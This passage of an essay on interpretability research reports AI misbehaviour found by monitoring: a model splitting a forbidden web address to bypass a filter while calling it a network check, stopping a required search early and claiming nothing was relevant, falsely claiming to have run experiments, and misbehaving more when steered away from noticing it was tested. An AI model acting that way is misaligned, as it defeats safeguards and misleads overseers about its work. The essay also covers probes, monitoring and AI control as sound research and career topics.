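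All 14 interventions reduced the model's remarks about being tested. Some also made it misbehave. The highest misbehavior rate was 8–9%, though most were between 0% and 5%. When the researchers steered with ten random SAE features instead, the model never misbehaved.

The main confounder is that a direction for "this is a test" might also contain something about behaving well. Steering away from it would then make the model behave worse even if its good behaviour had never depended on thinking it was being tested. Anthropic can't rule this out, but considers it less likely because the prompts don't mention good or bad behaviour. The steering may also have damaged the model's reasoning. In one scenario, the steered model deleted the incriminating files without discussing the decision, which is unusual when it misbehaves without steering. Steering with random features is a check on this, but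 their strength was matched to the other SAE features, not to the directions made from prompts, so the check is weaker for those directions.

The 8% figure is the highest of 14 results, all from an artificial intervention, so it is not Sonnet 4.5's true rate of misbehaviour. The effect was smaller or absent in other tests, and misbehaviour stayed at zero in a set of scenarios about financial crime. But the audit gave Anthropic good reason to distrust the original 0%, and some reassurance that even the worst result was no higher than the older model's. The usual remedy would be more realistic tests, which are hard to write because models can recognise text written by another model.

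By June 2026, Anthropic was using such tools throughout much of a model's training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 says probes for dishonesty, cheating and other problems checked every transcript during most of post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into an assistant. Another Claude model then investigated the worrying cases, mainly by translating the activations with natural language autoencoders. Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems that this monitoring uncovered, but it never trained the model directly on the probes' scores, the mistake Amodei warned against.

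In one case, Mythos 5 was supposed to search a knowledge base exhaustively, but it stopped after one search and declared there was nothing relevant. A probe for disobeying instructions flagged the transcript. The translated activations included a reference to running out of tokens, the units of text a model can process, although the model had 2.43 million left. Its written text contained no hint of this, so the tools gave developers an explanation to investigate that they could not have found in the transcript.

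Other examples are less impressive. Mythos 5 broke a forbidden web address into pieces to get past a filter, but in its written reasoning it described this as a check of whether the network was working. The translated activations described it as a trick to bypass the filter, but anyone who read the command could have seen that. The translations are mainly evidence that the model wasn't simply confused, and even that is uncertain because they can be hallucinated, as Anthropic warns.

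Researchers can check the translations against cases where the truth is already known. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one such case. An early version of the model said that a new game strategy had won "in my runs", although it had no way to run code. According to the translated activations, it had never run the experiment. This is encouraging, but Anthropic chose the example because it was interesting, so it doesn't show how often the translations are wrong.

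Given these cases, "roughly nonexistent" is too harsh a description of the returns by mid-2026. A leading company has used evidence from model internals to question a test result and to find problems during training. It is still unclear how many of those problems a careful reader of transcripts would have missed.

### Circuits or representations?

Hendrycks could accept nearly all of this evidence and still want less research on circuits. He and Hiscott recommend setting safety goals and working towards them directly at the level of representations. They say representation engineering has already made models more honest, harder to attack and less knowledgeable about dangerous subjects.

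The Sonnet 4.5 result fits this recommendation well. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that the best method was a steering vector made from a single pair of prompts, and that SAEs did not beat it despite years of work on them. Nanda's team describes the work as using "model internals but not interpretability", because its purpose was to control the model rather than understand it. Hendrycks would presumably call it representation engineering. The work did not require tracing a circuit, and neither do the probes that monitored Mythos 5.

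SAEs still deserve some of the credit. In longer, multi-turn tests, suppressing an SAE feature for "fake or suspicious content" increased several kinds of bad behaviour, as did suppressing at least one other direction. Researchers had noticed the feature because it became more active during training, and Peng and colleagues expect SAEs to be good at this kind of discovery.

The Sonnet audit also leaves a question for research on circuits, because steering alone could not show why the model's behaviour changed. Anthropic wrote that it did not yet understand the mechanism and that circuit-finding methods might help explain it. If those methods succeed, a result like the 8% would be much easier to interpret.

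## Choosing careers and funding when time is short

Research on circuits might one day explain results like those of the Sonnet 4.5 audit, but anyone choosing a career or a grant also needs to know whether it will do so in time. A common argument for doubting it runs as follows:

1. Fully understanding a large model would take decades at today's pace.
2. Very powerful AI is only a few years away.
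3. The research makes that AI safer only if researchers finish it first.
4. So anyone who expects powerful AI this soon should work on something else.

This argument counts only against ambitious interpretability. Probes don't require waiting decades, because companies already run them on commercial models. Ambitious research can probably also help before it is finished. SAEs came out of the ambitious programme, and researchers now use them to find concepts they weren't looking for.

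### Decades of research in a few months

Stefan Heimersheim, an interpretability researcher, replies that the argument leaves out why timelines would be short. In many short-timeline forecasts, powerful AI arrives quickly because AI systems take over AI research. Those systems could also do decades of interpretability research in months. Heimersheim expects interpretability to be about as easy to automate as other AI research, and perhaps easier because it depends less on hardware. Nanda's forecast also allows for this possibility.

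An invented example shows what this reply needs. Suppose a research programme needs 20 years of work at today's pace, the deadline is 4 years off, and AI speeds research up only in the last 1.5 years. If AI makes research *s* times as fast, the work done by the deadline, in years at today's pace, is

2.5 + 1.5 × *s*

A tenfold speed-up yields 17.5 years of work, and the programme fails. A twelvefold speed-up yields 20.5, and it succeeds. The result also depends heavily on how long the speed-up lasts before the deadline:

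| Speed-up | Work done if it lasts 1 year | If it lasts 1.5 years | If it lasts 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 5 years | 5.5 years | 6 years |
| Tenfold | 13 years | 17.5 years | 22 years |
| Twelvefold | 15 years | 20.5 years | 26 years |
| Twentyfold | 23 years | 32.5 years | 42 years |

These figures assume that AI speeds up every part of the work. One reader replied to Heimersheim that only the AI systems would get the extra decades, while people would struggle to understand what the systems developed. If a tenth of the work consists of checks that people must do at their usual speed, a twelvefold speed-up of the rest yields only about 11 years of work in total. Even infinitely fast AI would yield just 17.5 years, because the human checks would limit the overall speed-up to tenfold.

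AI development would speed up as well, so the example works only if the four-year deadline already accounts for this. If the estimate assumed today's pace, a twelvefold speed-up would compress the last 1.5 years of AI development into six or seven weeks. Interpretability researchers would then get only four years' worth of work done, the same as if nothing had sped up.

Automation would also benefit other safety research, so it alone is no reason to prefer interpretability. Heimersheim accepts that some other work, such as AI control and governance, becomes more important when time is short.

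Basic research done today may also not help the AI researchers much. In the example, people work for 2.5 years before the speed-up begins, and AI working twelve times faster could match that in two and a half months. The human work is worth more than that if it helps the AI systems choose which questions to pursue, as another reader argued. But a third reader suspected that AI might quickly reinvent earlier results, and worried that the first systems able to help might be scheming and hold back their best work. If powerful AI were less than three years away, this reader would give research that depends entirely on a huge speed-up about a third of the priority it would get if powerful AI were more than ten years away. The number is a guess, but a large discount seems right because such research needs both a big enough speed-up and enough time to use it.

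### How much research AI does today

The speed-up so far is far less than tenfold. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in its August 2026 Risk Report that AI made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe AI had doubled the pace. Even a doubling would give the programme in the example only 5.5 of the 20 years it needs.

AI's share of the work is growing quickly, though. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed three ways to track AI development, including how much of the research AI performs. According to Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026), Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, which means it can do most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervise. The Chinese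 technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that the figure is for August, up from below 1% in February, and that Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

The 26% figure is less reliable than it looks. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, and Claude models investigated how people and AI had carried out each task and rated how automated it was. The figure also measures who leads the work, which may change a lot before the work gets much faster.

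Research judgement is harder to measure. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an Anthropic experiment in which Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Its choice held up against the human researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

Epoch AI, a research group, got less favorable results when it tested six recent models on its everyday work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that no model met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a reason to be careful with Claude's ratings of Claude.

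Even so, the models are improving fast. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models averaged 65% in the October round. Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% in November. If the two rounds are comparable, that is a gain of about 17 percentage points in less than a month.

These weaknesses probably matter more in interpretability than in most AI research, because nobody has an answer key for what a network is computing. An AI that settles on its first explanation, and then prefers it to a better one, could produce decades' worth of mistakes very quickly, and people would not catch many of them by reading its work. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's monitoring flags about 100,000 transcripts of AI agents' work each week for further checks, and that about 50 of those reach a human reviewer. Heimersheim may be right that interpretability needs less hardware, but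 clearer tests of success would make it much easier to hand over to AI.

### The DeepMind team's advice

Google DeepMind's team has built its research programme around such tests. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from December 2025, is partly career advice for other researchers. It recommends starting with a safety goal for future AI, such as stopping models from behaving differently when someone is testing them. The researcher then chooses a proxy task, which stands in for the goal and can be measured on today's models. They try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt, reading the model's reasoning, and using probes or steering vectors, and move to more complicated methods only if these fail.

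Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang followed this approach in a project the team supervised. They wanted to control what a model learns when its training data contain a misleading cue that nobody can remove. Their proxy task was to stop a model from learning such a cue when every training example contained it, without changing the data. Several ideas failed, but removing the directions for unwanted concepts from the model's activations during training worked. The proxy task was useful because it exposed the failures, which might otherwise have looked like interesting findings about the model.

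Researchers can also start from curiosity, without a task in mind, but the team advises them to set a time limit. The team itself aims for two weeks, then looks for a task that would confirm what it has found. If it can't find one, it may extend the limit once before moving on.

A badly chosen proxy task can mislead researchers. For example, a lie detector that flags a model only when it writes "I should lie now" could get a perfect score on a test full of such cases and still miss strategic deception. The team therefore tells researchers to keep asking how their task might differ from the real goal.

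Nanda's team particularly values work that pays off within two to five years. It is unsure when powerful AI will arrive, but thinks short timelines are likely enough to matter and are the most important to influence. It would give similar advice if powerful AI were 20 years away, because it believes research progresses faster with frequent feedback. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda says he learned little in the first half of 2024, when his team was improving how well SAEs reconstructed activations. The work became more productive once the team asked what SAEs could do. Someone who expects powerful AI in 2040 could therefore accept most of the advice, but would have less reason to insist on results by 2030.

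### Would this advice have stopped Darwin?

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, objected that breakthroughs rarely start from a theory of how they will be useful. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict, before inventing their theories, how those theories would change the world, and considering only plans that would work within ten years. Ngo thinks this kind of planning steers people away from the open-ended curiosity behind important science. He also fears that pragmatic work will drift towards producing evidence to persuade politicians and company leaders, instead of making AI safer.

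Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind replied that the "vast, vast majority" of the world's progress is incremental. He argued that methods such as monitoring models' reasoning could prevent a catastrophe, even if nobody could be sure in advance that they would work. Ngo thinks relying on this is dangerous because it depends on luck. He wants research based on principles that would let people know beforehand whether a method will work.

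Pragmatic interpretability's own history offers some support for Ngo. According to the DeepMind team, the Sonnet 4.5 work began when Lindsey's group at Anthropic wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. In another project, Lindsey's group and its collaborators spent a month or two asking what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is before finding a direction in the activations that seemed to represent it. A strict two-week limit might have ended that project too early. The DeepMind team accepts that its rules matter less for Lindsey's group, which has good judgement and early access to new models, but doesn't expect this to be true of most researchers.

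Many of the practical benefits of Newton's and Darwin's theories took generations to arrive, however, so they are awkward examples for short timelines. Ngo's objection is a good reason for some people to keep doing curiosity-driven research, and the DeepMind team agrees that some should, but it is a weaker reason for more researchers to join them if powerful AI is three years away.

A different objection, raised by a critic in 2026, is that proxy tasks will crowd out understanding. Interpretability researchers must do the extra work of studying a model's internals, but they compete with black-box methods that don't require it. If funders and team leaders reward whatever improves a safety score, they will end up supporting only the interpretability research that beats those methods, whether or not it explains anything. The critic's example is natural language autoencoders, which may be useful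 for monitoring but can describe thoughts that the model never had.

The DeepMind team answers that a proxy task can itself test understanding. For example, a researcher who claims to know why a model resists shutdown can try to predict which small change to the prompt will stop the resistance. This answers the objection in principle, but teams still have to choose such tasks, and a company about to release a model will probably care more about reducing misbehaviour than about finding a correct explanation. On short timelines that may be the right choice, but it would be a mistake if the company needs the explanation to tell whether the fix will work on the next model.

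### Who should join the field

In the careers part of his July 2025 interview for 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, Nanda said that interpretability is probably too popular compared with other safety research, though he still wants more good people to join it. He thinks the field attracts people because many find the idea of understanding an alien mind irresistible, and he calls it "an enormous nerd snipe". It also has better teaching materials than newer areas such as AI control, and beginners can run experiments with free computing resources.

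Nanda advises people with no strong preference to choose something more neglected than mechanistic interpretability. One of his former students, Cody Rushing, moved to AI control at Redwood Research, which Nanda thinks is great. But he thinks all of AI safety has too few people, and that researchers can't switch between areas as easily as many assume. He would be much less effective in another field himself, partly because quick feedback motivates him.

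Since people are bad at judging where they fit, Nanda suggests trying several areas and applying widely. Beginners in interpretability can start with projects of about two weeks and don't need an advanced maths degree. Newcomers at MATS, a mentoring programme in Berkeley, often produce a top-conference paper within three or four months. This speed helps on short timelines, because someone who starts a five-year doctorate now may finish after the period they hoped to influence. Nanda mentioned employers including Anthropic, OpenAI, Goodfire, Transluce, and university groups at Harvard and Northeastern. He said his own team might hire in 2026.

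Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, gives a clearer idea of what the more neglected work might be. At the start of 2025 he sketched a plan for a world in which AI could replace a top researcher at a leading company by 2027, assuming no major breakthroughs in alignment before then. He put the measures he considered essential in a top layer:

- keeping models' written reasoning readable and faithful
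- monitoring models and controlling those that might be scheming
- studying how scheming arises
- testing models for dangerous abilities and tendencies
- protecting models from theft

Hobbhahn puts basic interpretability research in the second layer. He wants it to continue, but considers working out the fundamentals first "too risky of a bet" when time is short. He puts probes in the top layer, as a form of monitoring, because they take so little compute that a company could run thousands at once. His ranking agrees fairly well with the evidence from Anthropic's models, where the simplest tools have been among the most useful.

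One reader of the plan thought that readable reasoning and good monitoring would very probably be enough to stop the first AI that speeds up alignment research from scheming successfully, even without the other defences. Hobbhahn agreed that leaving out one defence would not make catastrophe near-certain, but said the risk would be far higher than he was willing to take. Another reader noted that the plan assumes governments will not step in, and so leaves out work that might persuade them to. Such work is also a career option, and may be the better one for people who doubt that any technical method will be ready.

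### Where the money goes

Hendrycks and Hiscott want fewer resources for mechanistic interpretability. Nanda told Wiblin that he did not want people to conclude that "we should massively scale down our investment". Researchers at Google DeepMind and Anthropic later shifted towards practical safety work, which is part of what Hendrycks asked for, but this is not evidence that the companies spend less.

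OpenAI is also using outside groups with relevant skills. In November 2026, its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce as independent assessors of its models and safeguards. Goodfire is an interpretability company, and Transluce is a nonprofit that does related work. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says its staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI reviewing how well the company's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

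Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but says the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged. The agreements show that a leading company wants these researchers' help. They are much weaker evidence for circuit research, because a review like Transluce's can succeed without tracing any circuits.

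Nanda said in July 2025 that Goodfire had recently raised $50 million, and that he was "baffled" that an interpretability start-up without a product could do so. Its investors presumably hope for a product that companies will buy, which may or may not be what safety most needs. A philanthropist who follows Hendrycks's advice would reduce funding for nonprofits, university groups and training programmes that depend on donations, but would not affect commercial investment or the budgets of teams inside AI companies. The groups that lose funding would include any that do the independent checking that companies have less reason to fund.

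No reliable total exists for philanthropic or commercial spending on interpretability. Any total would depend on whether it included work on probes, which the narrow definition of the field leaves out. Companies' figures for computing power can't replace a spending total. According to IT之家, Anthropic measured how it divided its computing power between AI development and safety research during one week in July 2026, but warned that the split doesn't show its overall effort because safety research usually needs less computing power.

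Costs also vary widely between methods. Wiblin reports that the SAEs Nanda's team built for the Gemma 2 models took 20 petabytes of storage and about as much computing power as GPT-3. The best steering vector in the Sonnet 4.5 audit, by contrast, came from a single pair of prompts. A funder could therefore save a lot of money by being strict about large SAE projects while still paying for cheaper work.

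More money won't necessarily produce more good researchers. Nanda, who had supervised about 50 people by the time of the interview, says that teams can grow only so fast and that experienced researchers can supervise only so many people. Grants for beginners will do little good unless someone has time to teach them, so a funder with only a few years may do better to pay for experienced researchers' time.
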